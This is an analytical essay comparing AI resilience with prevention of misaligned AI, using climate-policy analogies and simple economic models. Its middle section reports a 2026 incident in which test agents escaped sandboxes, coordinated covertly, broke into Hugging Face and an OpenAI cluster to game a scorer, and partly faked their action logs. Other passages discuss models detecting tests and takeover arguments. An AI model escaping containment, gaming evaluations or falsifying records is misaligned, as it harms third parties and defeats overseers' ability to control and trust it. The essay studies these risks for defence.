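# Societal resilience and the prevention of misaligned AI: whether each crowds out the other

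## Prevention, resilience and the comparison with climate policy

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Two strategies can reduce the harm from such systems. Prevention makes it less likely that anyone builds or releases one. It includes alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend), testing before release, and limits on development. Resilience is a society's capacity to avoid, withstand and recover from harm by AI systems that already exist. Backup power in hospitals adds to it, as do plans to divide a computer network so that trouble in one part does not spread.

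Some researchers want more resilience. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) complains that writing on loss of control deals almost exclusively with alignment and prevention. Loss of control here means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

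If governments and companies take this advice, prevention might carry on as before. It might also suffer, because money and staff move to resilience work or because people who feel safer demand less of developers. Climate researchers have had a similar argument for over thirty years about whether preparing for a warmer world weakens the effort to stop the warming.

### The path from an AI system to harm

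*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a causal chain with five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In email fraud, for example, a company trains a model that writes fluent, personal messages (development) and sells access to it (diffusion). A criminal uses the model to write to every employee of a firm, posing each time as a colleague (use). One employee types a password into a fake page, and the criminal gets into the firm's files (initial harm). The criminal then sells their contents (impact). The paper's version of this example can end in deaths, because the firm makes arms and the buyer is a foreign state that copies a weapon.

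Prevention acts on the first two steps. The AI company could decline to train such a model, train it to refuse suspicious requests, or release it to a few customers first and watch what they do. Resilience acts on the last three steps, where Bernardi and colleagues sort the measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. The targeted firm can keep its staff's contact details off the internet, teach employees to recognise fake messages, and restrict access to its most sensitive files. These measures all assume that the model exists and is available. Bernardi and colleagues call them "adaptation" and reserve "resilience" for the capacity to carry them out. Here, "resilience" covers both, so that "adaptation" can keep its climate meaning.

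They give three reasons why prevention will not be enough. First, training gets cheaper, so more organisations can do it. The computing for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost at least $4.6 million by one estimate, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Second, safeguards fail, or people remove them. Third, restrictions on a capability block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model that refuses to discuss viruses can't help a medical student study them. The first reason also applies to misalignment, because each additional developer adds to the chance that someone will build a misaligned system. The other two are mostly about people who obtain a capable tool and misuse it.

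Most writing on AI resilience shares this concern with human misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, has a table of resilience measures with rows for biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, and synthetic media and manipulation. Only the last, general row has an entry for AI systems that fail through their own errors or unexpected behaviour. The resilience goals in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also begin with biological, chemical, cyber and deepfake threats, followed by public education about propaganda and scams. Other work looks beyond misuse. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues for resilience to harms that emerge when AI systems, people and institutions interact. Two of the three examples that Bernardi and colleagues work through, election manipulation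 and cyberterrorism, are misuse, but the third is a gradual loss of control in which institutions hand decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better, with nobody intending harm.

Together with Gruetzemacher's complaint, this points to a gap in the literature. Specialists in loss of control write mostly about prevention, and specialists in resilience write mostly about misuse. The least has been written about resilience against misaligned systems, the kind of resilience that competes most directly with alignment research for attention.

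The five steps also fit a misaligned system less well. Bernardi and colleagues concede in a footnote that "operation" would be a more general word than "use", because a system outside human control may have no user. Such a system can also, in principle, go from development to harm without diffusion, because it can cause harm before anyone releases it. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, point to recent incidents in which autonomous agents from several leading AI companies escaped their testing environments.

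The two strategies also overlap. Bernardi and colleagues include heavy investment in making AI systems act in accordance with human wishes among the defences against loss of control, but by any ordinary definition this is alignment research and therefore prevention. A workable test is to count a measure as prevention if it changes which systems people build or release, and as resilience if it changes what a system can do to the world once it is running. Security controls on a developer's own test environment are still hard to classify under this test.

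### Mitigation and adaptation

Climate policy also has two strategies, mitigation and adaptation. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, for example by replacing a coal plant with wind turbines, or enlarging the forests and other "sinks" that absorb these gases. Adaptation means adjusting to the actual or expected climate so that a given amount of warming does less harm. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi's plain-language companion to the paper, gives flood defences and a change of crops as examples. Both definitions follow *Annex I*, the glossary to the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

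Bernardi and colleagues liken prevention to climate mitigation, because both tackle a risk at its source, and resilience to climate adaptation, because both reduce the damage from harm that isn't prevented.

Two further terms from the glossary also apply to AI. Residual risk is the risk that remains after both strategies have been applied. An adaptation limit is the point past which adaptive action can no longer protect people from intolerable risk. The limit is "hard" if no such action is possible and "soft" if options may exist but are not currently available. Gruetzemacher draws a similar distinction for AI between situations where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. Gruetzemacher also argues that engineering done in advance can move a situation from impossible to extremely costly, which, if correct, means that some limits that look hard today are soft.

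### What crowding out means

Crowding out occurs when an increase in one kind of effort reduces the other, and crowding in occurs when it increases the other. For money, the displacement rate measures the size of the effect. If an extra dollar for resilience reduces prevention spending by 30 cents, the rate is 0.3. Causation is hard to establish, because a government that raises one budget and cuts the other in the same year may have had separate reasons for each.

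Writers in this debate often confuse moral hazard with risk compensation. Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else, or some protection, will absorb part of the loss. The textbook case is a car owner who stops locking the car because it is fully insured. Risk compensation is behaving more riskily because one feels safer, whoever bears the loss. For example, a skier might buy a helmet and then pick steeper slopes, even though nobody else would suffer the broken leg. The distinction matters for AI because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, developers currently bear only part of the potential losses from the risks they create.

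Two efforts are substitutes if doing more of one lowers the value of adding to the other, and complements if it raises that value. These terms describe the value of the efforts, not how people behave. If a fire would destroy $1 million of goods in a warehouse, a safety inspection that lowers the yearly chance of fire by one percentage point is worth $10,000 a year. If the owner installs sprinklers that limit the damage from any fire to $100,000, the same inspection is worth only $1,000 a year, so sprinklers and inspections are substitutes. A smoke alarm and a nearby fire station are complements, because the alarm is more useful when a crew can arrive in time.

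Klein, Huq and colleagues (2007), in *Inter-relationships between adaptation and mitigation*, a chapter of the IPCC's fourth assessment, define substitutability more loosely, as the extent to which one response can replace the other and produce an outcome of equal value. They conclude that at the most general level mitigation and adaptation are both substitutes and complements. The more the world cuts emissions, the less adaptation it needs. But adaptation also depends on mitigation, because without any cuts, warming is likely to reach a level at which adaptation becomes impossible for some natural systems and very expensive for most human ones.

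Even when two efforts are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, spending more on one can leave less for the other if the budget is fixed. If they are substitutes, doing less of one after an increase in the other may be sensible. Evidence of crowding out therefore does not by itself show that anyone has made a mistake.

### Where the comparison holds and where it weakens

The distinction between mitigation and adaptation in climate policy also applies to AI. Klein and colleagues observe that mitigation reduces all the impacts of climate change, whereas adaptation is selective. Likewise, never running a misaligned system prevents every harm it would have done, while a better-protected power grid helps only with attacks on the grid.

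The split between shared and local benefits also applies to AI, though less sharply. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions benefits the whole world, while a sea wall benefits the town behind it. According to Klein and colleagues, this is why the push for mitigation has tended to come from international agreements, and most adaptation from people protecting themselves. Similarly, a laboratory's decision not to build a dangerous system protects every country, while a bank's offline backups protect mainly the bank. But much of AI resilience is less local than a sea wall. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, protects people who have no connection to the companies that do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the benefits of resilience as diffuse and warns that individual actors may underinvest as a result. The temptation to leave the work to others, which in climate policy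 mainly affects mitigation, may therefore affect both strategies in AI.

The comparison with climate policy is weaker on measurement. Emissions have a common unit, the carbon dioxide equivalent, so analysts can compare the cost per ton of different ways of cutting them. Alignment research has no such unit. Resilience and climate adaptation are more alike, because the benefits of neither fit a single scale. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), for instance, uses lists of risk-reducing measures as stand-ins for a society's vulnerability and its capacities to cope and adapt. The hazard is also harder to predict. Régis and colleagues argue that governments cannot reliably predict the probability, timing or severity of many AI risks, and Bernardi and colleagues consider the causal role of AI far more indirect and unpredictable than the mechanisms behind climate change.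 A finance ministry can therefore estimate the warming it accepts when it moves money from mitigation to adaptation, but it has no comparable way to estimate the risk it accepts when it moves money from alignment to resilience.

Warming also leaves time to correct a bad split between prevention and resilience. Klein and colleagues describe climate policy as a cycle of acting, learning and acting again. A misaligned system that seized control quickly and permanently would end that cycle. But the climate can also change abruptly, although the IPCC's glossary counts a large change as abrupt if it takes "a few decades or less", a period that would cover the whole rise of modern AI. An AI disaster could also be gradual. Gruetzemacher counts as an accidental loss of control the case of a society that depends on AI for so long that it loses the skills to do without it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*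 (2026) treats some loss of control as commonplace and holds that a loss caused by AI may be recoverable, but only where systems exist to absorb failures, reset and rebuild. Recovery would therefore require resilience. Climate experience is a better guide to these slow, recoverable cases than to a takeover.

A misaligned AI system, unlike the climate, might actively work against the defences people build. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, which stops once people break the links between the systems involved, from adversarial loss of control, in which an intelligent opponent adapts to each countermeasure. Such an opponent could leave dormant copies of itself on other devices and start again when the emergency measures end. Engineers can calculate how high a sea wall a given storm requires, but they have no comparable calculation for an adversary that may be more capable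 than they are. Estimates of how much damage climate adaptation averts are therefore of little use for estimating how much resilience to AI would avert. Climate studies of how voters, donors and governments react to the promise of protection apply better, since the same people are reacting, though they may respond differently to a familiar hazard like flooding than to an unfamiliar one.

AI also changes faster than the climate. The benefits of today's emission cuts will take several decades to appear because greenhouse gases stay in the air so long, whereas AI changes from month to month and its use spreads quickly. Régis and colleagues cite OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. But Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that safety-critical fields adopt AI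 decades after its invention. These fields have good reason to be cautious. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Slow adoption gives societies time to prepare when the danger comes from a system that a hospital or court chooses to install, but not when a system gets out of the laboratory by itself. Societies are also slow to prepare for almost anything. Bernardi and colleagues note that they took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Much adaptation to warming can happen as the warming appears, but resilience to AI may have to be built before anyone has seen the harm.

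Resilience and prevention could each crowd out the other. Better protection might lower the returns to prevention, weaken public support for it, let groups with their own protection stop contributing to it, encourage developers to take more risks, or draw away money and skilled people. A focus on prevention could also hold back resilience, much as the IPCC's second assessment paid little attention to adaptation when climate policy still centred on energy. One effect can occur without the other. For example, a government might cut alignment grants to pay for a stronger power grid, even though a new alignment laboratory would take no resources from the grid.

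## What resilience can do against a misaligned system

How much protection resilience gives against a misaligned system depends on what the system can do and whether it works against the people trying to stop it. The less protection resilience gives, the more is lost when it draws money away from prevention.

### Measures against loss of control

Bernardi and colleagues apply avoidance, defence and remedy to their scenario of gradual loss of control, in which AI systems replace company directors, policymakers and military commanders until nobody can oversee high-stakes decisions.

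Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or more costly. For this scenario, Bernardi and colleagues suggest rules that keep AI out of certain industries and government roles until it has proved trustworthy, on the model of drug trials. Such rules assume that a system gains power only when an institution grants it, and that the system will behave the same way after the trial as during it. But unlike a drug, a misaligned model could recognise that it was in a trial and behave well until the trial ended. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

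Bernardi and colleagues also borrow a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial keeps the system away from something it needs, such as a bank account or the controls of a machine, and works whatever the system's intent, as long as the barrier holds. Punishment works only on a target with something to lose. A heavy fine may deter a company from running a dangerous system, but it is hard to say what would deter the system itself.

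Where institutions use AI for important decisions, defence means stopping bad decisions from taking effect. A law could require human approval, as a 2023 bill in the United States Senate proposed for the launch of nuclear weapons. Auditors could examine AI decisions before anyone acts on them, and other people could test the audits by trying to defeat them. Protection for whistleblowers would encourage staff to report problems. All of this assumes that a person can understand a decision well enough to reject a bad one, and that the system waits for the answer. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that as systems improve, people may no longer be able to check the systems' work unaided, and institutions may turn to AI auditors, which deepens their dependence on AI.

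Once an AI system has begun to cause harm, government agencies could remove it from its role, much as competition authorities step in against corporate decisions that hurt consumers. Institutions could also share incident reports, so that people can see a pattern in failures that look isolated within one hospital or ministry. Removal works only if the system does not resist and people can manage without it. The second condition is a reason to prepare society to live through a shutdown of its AI systems. Incident reports help only if the early failures are visible and small enough for society to survive.

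Most of these measures would work against a system that makes poor decisions but fail against one that hides its aims. Bernardi and colleagues offer them as illustrations and make no claim about their merits. Some of the measures they list against cyberterrorism depend less on the source of the threat. A hospital's backup generator and a rehearsed plan for restarting the power grid are useful no matter who or what caused the blackout.

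Another of their recommendations is much less useful when the attacker is a misaligned system. They want developers to give defenders access to the best AI, so that defenders can find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them with older, widely available models. The plan relies on defenders having newer models than criminals can get, and they lose that advantage if the attacker is itself one of the newest models.

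### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of AI agents (AI models that plan and carry out actions by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Hugging Face had no role in building the agents. OpenAI was testing them with ExploitGym, a set of tests that measure how well a model can attack software. It ran them in isolated environments, with some safeguards switched off to see their full ability, but some of them reached the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

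The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

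The agents were trying to pass their test. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. On either account, the agents were misaligned in the sense used here, because they pursued a passing score by means their developer had not intended. Their written reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. An engineer at Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious.

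People had several chances to notice. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, its shorter *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not grasp that the board existed or mattered |
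| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI found that someone had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, closed some weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7 |
| By July 13 | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the break-in | Hugging Face cut off access on July 13 and went public on July 16 |
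| July 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity again | OpenAI began to stop the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face, the victim, reacted faster than OpenAI, the developer. Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's internal systems on July 11, and the company shut them out about two and a half days later. OpenAI let the testing continue for about three weeks after the June 27 alert, apart from a short pause in early July. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI did not realise its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

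Hugging Face could also have responded faster. Several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody escalated or connected them in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the technology firm noze's summary of the company's later report. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day.

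Hugging Face also used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. A public model was therefore good enough to work out what an unreleased one had done. This suggests that defenders are not helpless when an attacker has better AI, although analysing an attack afterwards is easier than stopping one in progress.

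The damage was modest. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, copied four private code repositories and saw some internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and noze reports that its review found no effect on customers' or partners' data.

Resilience deserves only part of the credit for stopping the attack. METR found that a large share of the agents, including every central coordinator that it could identify, had stopped at the same moment early on July 12. METR does not know why. By the time Hugging Face cut the connection the next day, the attack had already lost most of its force.

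The agents' narrow aim also limited the harm. They had no interest in Hugging Face's customers and made little effort to hide from people. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% faked small parts of them. But in every case METR saw, the agent's reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer. A system that wanted to do damage or stay hidden from human staff could have used the same access very differently.

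Between July 13 and July 19, after the agents' access to Hugging Face had been cut off, agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. Some of them ran on a different internal model. They used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. Gruetzemacher's concern about an adversary that leaves dormant copies of itself is more extreme, but the practical problem is similar, because an incomplete clean-up can leave the next system a way in.

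OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have made a large difference. In its experiments after the incident, agents with the instructions and software that customers get were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. OpenAI also found that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Both results are preliminary. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR did not investigate how effective the safeguards were or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

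METR's difficulties are relevant to the audits that Bernardi and colleagues propose. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and could not read them all, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but is not confident that it would have caught them, and it did find that the model described other agents' conduct too charitably. In their scenario, Bernardi and colleagues treat institutions' dependence on AI auditors as a future worry, but METR already had to rely on one.

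### Testing and measuring resilience

The Hugging Face incident was an unplanned test of resilience, and planned tests have barely begun. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ends its discussion of risk management with a section on societal resilience. According to *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, that section presents resilience as an area for further investigation, and policymakers are still deciding how to fund and evaluate such measures. In a foreword to the safety report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls the world's frameworks for managing AI risk immature and short of quantitative benchmarks.

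Some resilience measures are easy to test. A company can train half its staff to recognise fraudulent emails, send fake ones to everybody and compare the results. Bernardi and colleagues mention controlled trials, modelling and natural experiments as ways to evaluate such measures. But nobody can run a controlled trial to find out how well a measure would work after a government has lost control of its AI systems.

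Where trials are impossible, researchers can look for signs that a society would cope. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring resilience through indicators, which are observable facts that stand in for qualities that can't be observed directly. They group the indicators into three categories. Vulnerability covers background conditions that expose a country to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is the ability to respond to a shock and recover from it, with indicators such as the supply of cybersecurity professionals and how quickly organisations install security fixes. Adaptive capacity covers slower work such as training programmes and security standards.

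A trial of the framework on Australia, using public data, identified practical improvements, including better medical stockpiles and closer attention to cybersecurity in government. It could not show whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined an adequate level and there were no scores from other countries for comparison. Many of the sources were themselves rankings, which show how countries compare but not whether any of them is safe.

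Indicators can also mislead. The Global Health Security Index, one of the more useful sources for Australia, rates countries on their readiness for epidemics. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and both then had high death rates from Covid-19. Plans and equipment help little if a government does not use them well, and an index of resources can't easily measure judgement under pressure.

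The framework has a further gap for misaligned systems, because its prototype covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. Even the cyber indicators would have provided little information about the July incident. Hugging Face had skilled staff and AI-assisted monitoring, but the agents found previously unknown weaknesses that had no fix yet. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* extends the method to companies that deploy AI agents and tries it on Microsoft's public documents. Such documents describe what a company offers its customers, not how its products behave in an emergency. The paper also raises the objection that talk of resilience can shift responsibility from those who create a risk to those who must live with it. Hugging Face is a fair example, because it had no say in OpenAI's tests.

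Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society did nothing meaningful in response, but decided that this definition would be too hard to put into practice. Yet that harm is close to what a government would need to know before letting resilience replace some prevention. A government cannot tell from the number of cybersecurity graduates how much harm they would avert.

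### The dispute over superintelligence

Some writers think better measurement would not matter. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a society could do nothing to save itself once a misaligned superintelligence exists. They define superintelligence as an AI far better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning. They expect such a system to have goals that nobody chose, because developers cannot specify what goals training will produce. They also expect it to wipe out humanity, either because humans are an obstacle or as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for something else.

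Yudkowsky and Soares begin their case against resilience with a comparison to chess. An amateur who plays a top chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. In the same way, they argue, people can expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how. They compare humanity to Aztec soldiers who saw Spanish ships arrive and had no idea what a gun was. Defenders prepare for the attacks they can imagine, and a much more intelligent opponent would choose one they can't. Keeping the system away from machinery would not help for long, since it could pay people to act for it or deceive them into doing so. Defenders also could not learn from defeat, because methods developed on systems too weak to take over would have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide halt to the development of such systems.

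In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor reply to this kind of argument by distinguishing intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge, tools and institutions. An intelligent system without money, equipment or authority would likewise have little power, and people decide how much of these to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit that power with existing engineering methods, such as monitoring, fail-safes, and permissions no wider than a task requires. They also doubt that organisations would entrust important decisions to a system that had not proved itself on smaller ones.

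The events of July count against part of this reply. The agents took access to Hugging Face that nobody had given them, and no organisation had to trust them first. They also created something like an institution. METR describes one agent that handed out hundreds of assignments, as well as shared rules for pausing or vetoing actions. Agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR thinks the group achieved results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message, so if power comes from organisation, AI agents can acquire some of it quickly.

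The same record supports Narayanan and Kapoor on another point. The agents spent days trying to get around a check that the scorer, as OpenAI had set it up, did not perform. They had a correct answer that would have passed, and their work did not improve their scores. They could not see how OpenAI had configured its software, and they could not have worked it out by reasoning. They also got in each other's way, and some crashed their own runs during experiments. Throughout, they depended on OpenAI's computers.

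Yudkowsky and Soares could correctly answer that these agents were not superintelligent. Their claim concerns a much wider gap in ability, so evidence from weaker systems cannot refute it. But the chess comparison proves less than it seems to, because a chess program starts with the same pieces as its opponent. With only a king, it can't win, however well it plays. The restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor favour are meant to limit AI systems' resources in a similar way. However, an AI system can acquire more resources as it operates, as the agents did when they went from an isolated test to control of machines at two companies.

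The disagreement is therefore about how long access restrictions can hold against a system of a given ability. People can test this on systems whose escape would be survivable, but nobody can safely test it on much stronger ones, and success against weaker systems is a poor guide. Yudkowsky and Soares have the better argument on that point. They are less convincing when they treat all resilience as useless, because the same measures may contain a weaker misaligned system and give people a reason to stop before they build a stronger one.

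That benefit depends on whether people act on the warning. OpenAI had signs of trouble in May, June and early July, and each time testing continued or resumed. It now calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it is tightening its controls. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggests the incident might be the last such warning.

### Where resilience stops working

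Resilience plausibly works against systems that make bad decisions in jobs people have given them, and against agents about as capable as July's if their aims are narrow. Beyond that, its effectiveness depends as much on a system's aims as on its ability. Society can more easily survive a very capable system that aims to raise its test score than a less capable one that aims to disable a power grid. A government that plans only for the first kind will overestimate how much prevention it can do without.

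One sign that resilience is nearing its limit would be a system that can keep running without its owner's consent. OpenAI could end the July activity because the model ran on the company's own computers. Once a system can copy itself to machines elsewhere and pay for them, shutting it down means finding every copy, including those in countries that may not cooperate.

Another is the ability to deceive human investigators. People could reconstruct the July attack because the agents left most of their records intact and wrote down what they were doing. METR found only small, obvious fakes, but accepts that it may have missed more skilful ones. If a system could reliably falsify its records, audits and incident reports would lose most of their value, though records the system cannot reach would stay useful for longer.

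Resilience also depends on responding before the damage is done. Hugging Face took days to respond, and a system that could cause permanent damage within an hour would have done so long before then. Faster alerts and automatic cut-offs can shorten the response. Offline backups and equipment that people can operate by hand help more, because they work even if nobody notices the attack in time. Backups and manual equipment would not, however, protect people from a system that set out to kill them.

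Developers and governments could test for some of this before an emergency, and they would learn more about misaligned systems than they can from the indicators now available. In an exercise, a team could release harmless agents into a network without telling the defenders when, then measure how long the defenders take to notice and whether they can stop every agent. OpenAI's experience suggests that stopping every agent is harder than it sounds. It had reported the whole family of research models shut down by July 23, but on July 29 it found another version still running.

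## When better protection lowers the value of prevention

Better protection against AI failures may reduce a society's need for prevention, just as sprinklers make a fire inspection less valuable. Economists have studied this trade-off for more than fifty years. Their models help determine how much less prevention a well-informed government would want, and when cutting back would be a mistake.

### The chance of a loss and its size

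In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways to reduce a risk without buying insurance: self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, and self-insurance, which lowers its size. A good lock makes a burglary less likely, while keeping the jewellery at a bank limits what a burglar can take. In their survey *Prevention and Precaution*, Courbage, Peter and colleagues use the same definitions but call both activities "prevention". Here, "prevention" means only self-protection, and "resilience" means self-insurance.

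The IPCC's third assessment applied the distinction to climate policy in *Adaptation and Mitigation Costs and the Linkages between Them*. Cutting emissions lowers the chance of a worse climate, and adaptation makes a worse climate less harmful. The distinction fits climate change only loosely, because warming is a matter of degree rather than an event that either happens or doesn't. In *Policy tradeoffs under risk of abrupt climate change*, Tsur and Zemel (2015) study a case closer to that of AI, a sudden catastrophe that mitigation can delay or prevent and adaptation can make less damaging.

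Suppose a government spends x on prevention and y on resilience. The chance of a disaster, p(x), falls as x rises, and the loss from a disaster, L(y), falls as y rises. The government wants the lowest total cost:

p(x)L(y) + x + y

The expected loss is p(x)L(y), the chance of a disaster multiplied by its size. One more dollar of prevention lowers the chance by −p′(x), where the slope p′(x) is negative because prevention reduces the chance, and so averts −p′(x)L(y) of expected loss. The government should keep spending on prevention until the next dollar averts only a dollar of expected loss. If resilience halves L(y), it halves the return on every dollar of prevention, and the government should stop sooner. A dollar of resilience averts −p(x)L′(y), which likewise shrinks as prevention lowers p(x), so the two efforts are substitutes.

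### A worked example

The numbers below are invented for illustration, and amounts are in billions of dollars. Let p = 0.2/(1 + x) and L = 1000/(1 + y), so a government that spends nothing faces a 20% chance of losing $1,000 billion.

If no resilience is available, the next dollar of prevention averts 200/(1 + x)² of expected loss. That return falls to one dollar when 1 + x equals the square root of 200, about 14.1, so the best x is 13.1. If the government can buy resilience too, the best x and y are equal, because both enter the formulas in the same way. The best x then satisfies (1 + x)³ = 200, so x and y are each about 4.8.

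| Situation | Prevention (x) | Resilience (y) | Chance of disaster | Loss if it happens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resilience available | 13.1 | 0 | 1.4% | 1,000 | 27.3 |
| Government chooses both freely | 4.8 | 4.8 | 3.4% | 171 | 15.5 |
| Resilience cannot touch half the loss | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.7% | 670 | 24.1 |
| Resilience cannot touch half the loss, but the government believes it can | 4.8 | 4.8 | 3.4% | 586 | 29.7 |

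When the government can choose how much to spend on both resilience and prevention, it cuts prevention by almost two thirds, and the chance of a disaster more than doubles. It is still much better off, because a disaster now costs 171 instead of 1,000. Each dollar spent on resilience displaces about $1.70 of prevention, without anyone making a mistake.

The result changes if resilience cannot reduce part of the loss. With a misaligned system, that part might include deaths or a permanent loss of control. If it makes up half the loss, L becomes 500 + 500/(1 + y), and the best level of prevention rises to 10.6, most of the way back to its level without resilience.

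The last row is the most worrying for AI. The government plans as if resilience worked on the whole loss, when it works on only half. The total cost is 29.7, which is higher than if resilience had never existed. Resilience still does some good, but the government loses more by cutting prevention in return for protection it doesn't have. This mistake is easy to make because nobody has a reliable measure of how much harm resilience would avert.

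The example also simplifies real decisions by treating a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 10. A cautious government would pay extra to avoid the worst case. Prevention makes the disaster less likely but doesn't reduce the damage if it happens. A government that spends 13.1 on prevention and suffers the disaster anyway loses 1,013 in total, compared with 181 for one that split its spending between prevention and resilience. Caution can therefore favour resilience, but only if resilience would reduce the losses in the worst case.

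Prevention may also be available only as large, indivisible projects. Suppose a testing laboratory would cost 10 and lower the chance of disaster from 20% to 5%. Because it cuts the risk by 15 percentage points, it is worth building only if a disaster would cause a loss of more than about 67. If resilience lowered the loss from 70 to 60, the government would drop the laboratory, so a small gain in protection can end a whole programme. Peter (2025), in *The Self-Protection Problem*, cautions that even the simplest model of self-protection may not be mathematically well behaved, and that it has been very hard to derive clear predictions about how people will respond to a change.

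### Who bears the loss

We have assumed so far that the government choosing the level of prevention also bears the whole loss. But AI developers choose much of the prevention themselves and bear only part of the loss.

Suppose the formulas from the example still hold, but a developer chooses x and bears only a tenth of any loss. Without resilience, it spends 3.5 on prevention instead of 13.1. The chance of disaster is 4.5%, and the total cost to everyone, including the developer, is 48.2. If a government then spends 4.8 on resilience, the developer has less to lose, so it cuts prevention to 0.8 and the chance of disaster rises to 10.8%.

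Resilience is still worth buying in this case because it lowers the total cost to 24.2. But the total would have been 16.0 if the developer had kept its prevention at 3.5. Cutting back saved the developer 2.6 but added 10.8 to the expected loss, nine tenths of which fell on other people. Crowding out is therefore harmful here, although it was efficient when the chooser bore the whole loss.

This is a reason to adopt resilience together with rules that keep prevention from falling. In the example, a rule holding the developer to its earlier, inadequate level of prevention would bring the total cost within 0.5 of the lowest possible. Giving up resilience to keep the developer careful would leave the total cost much higher. The exception is protection that covers only the people who choose the level of prevention, since it weakens their reason to be careful and does nothing for anyone else.

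Insurance may offer another remedy. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) recounts Ehrlich and Becker's finding that bought insurance is a substitute for self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, but can complement self-protection, which makes the loss less likely. A homeowner with full cover has little reason to move the jewellery to a bank. But an insurer that can inspect the locks may charge less for a house with good ones, which gives the owner a reason to fit them. Protection funded by taxpayers doesn't charge careless developers more, but a compensation fund for AI accidents could do so if developers paid into it and careful ones paid less.

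### When prevention and resilience are complements

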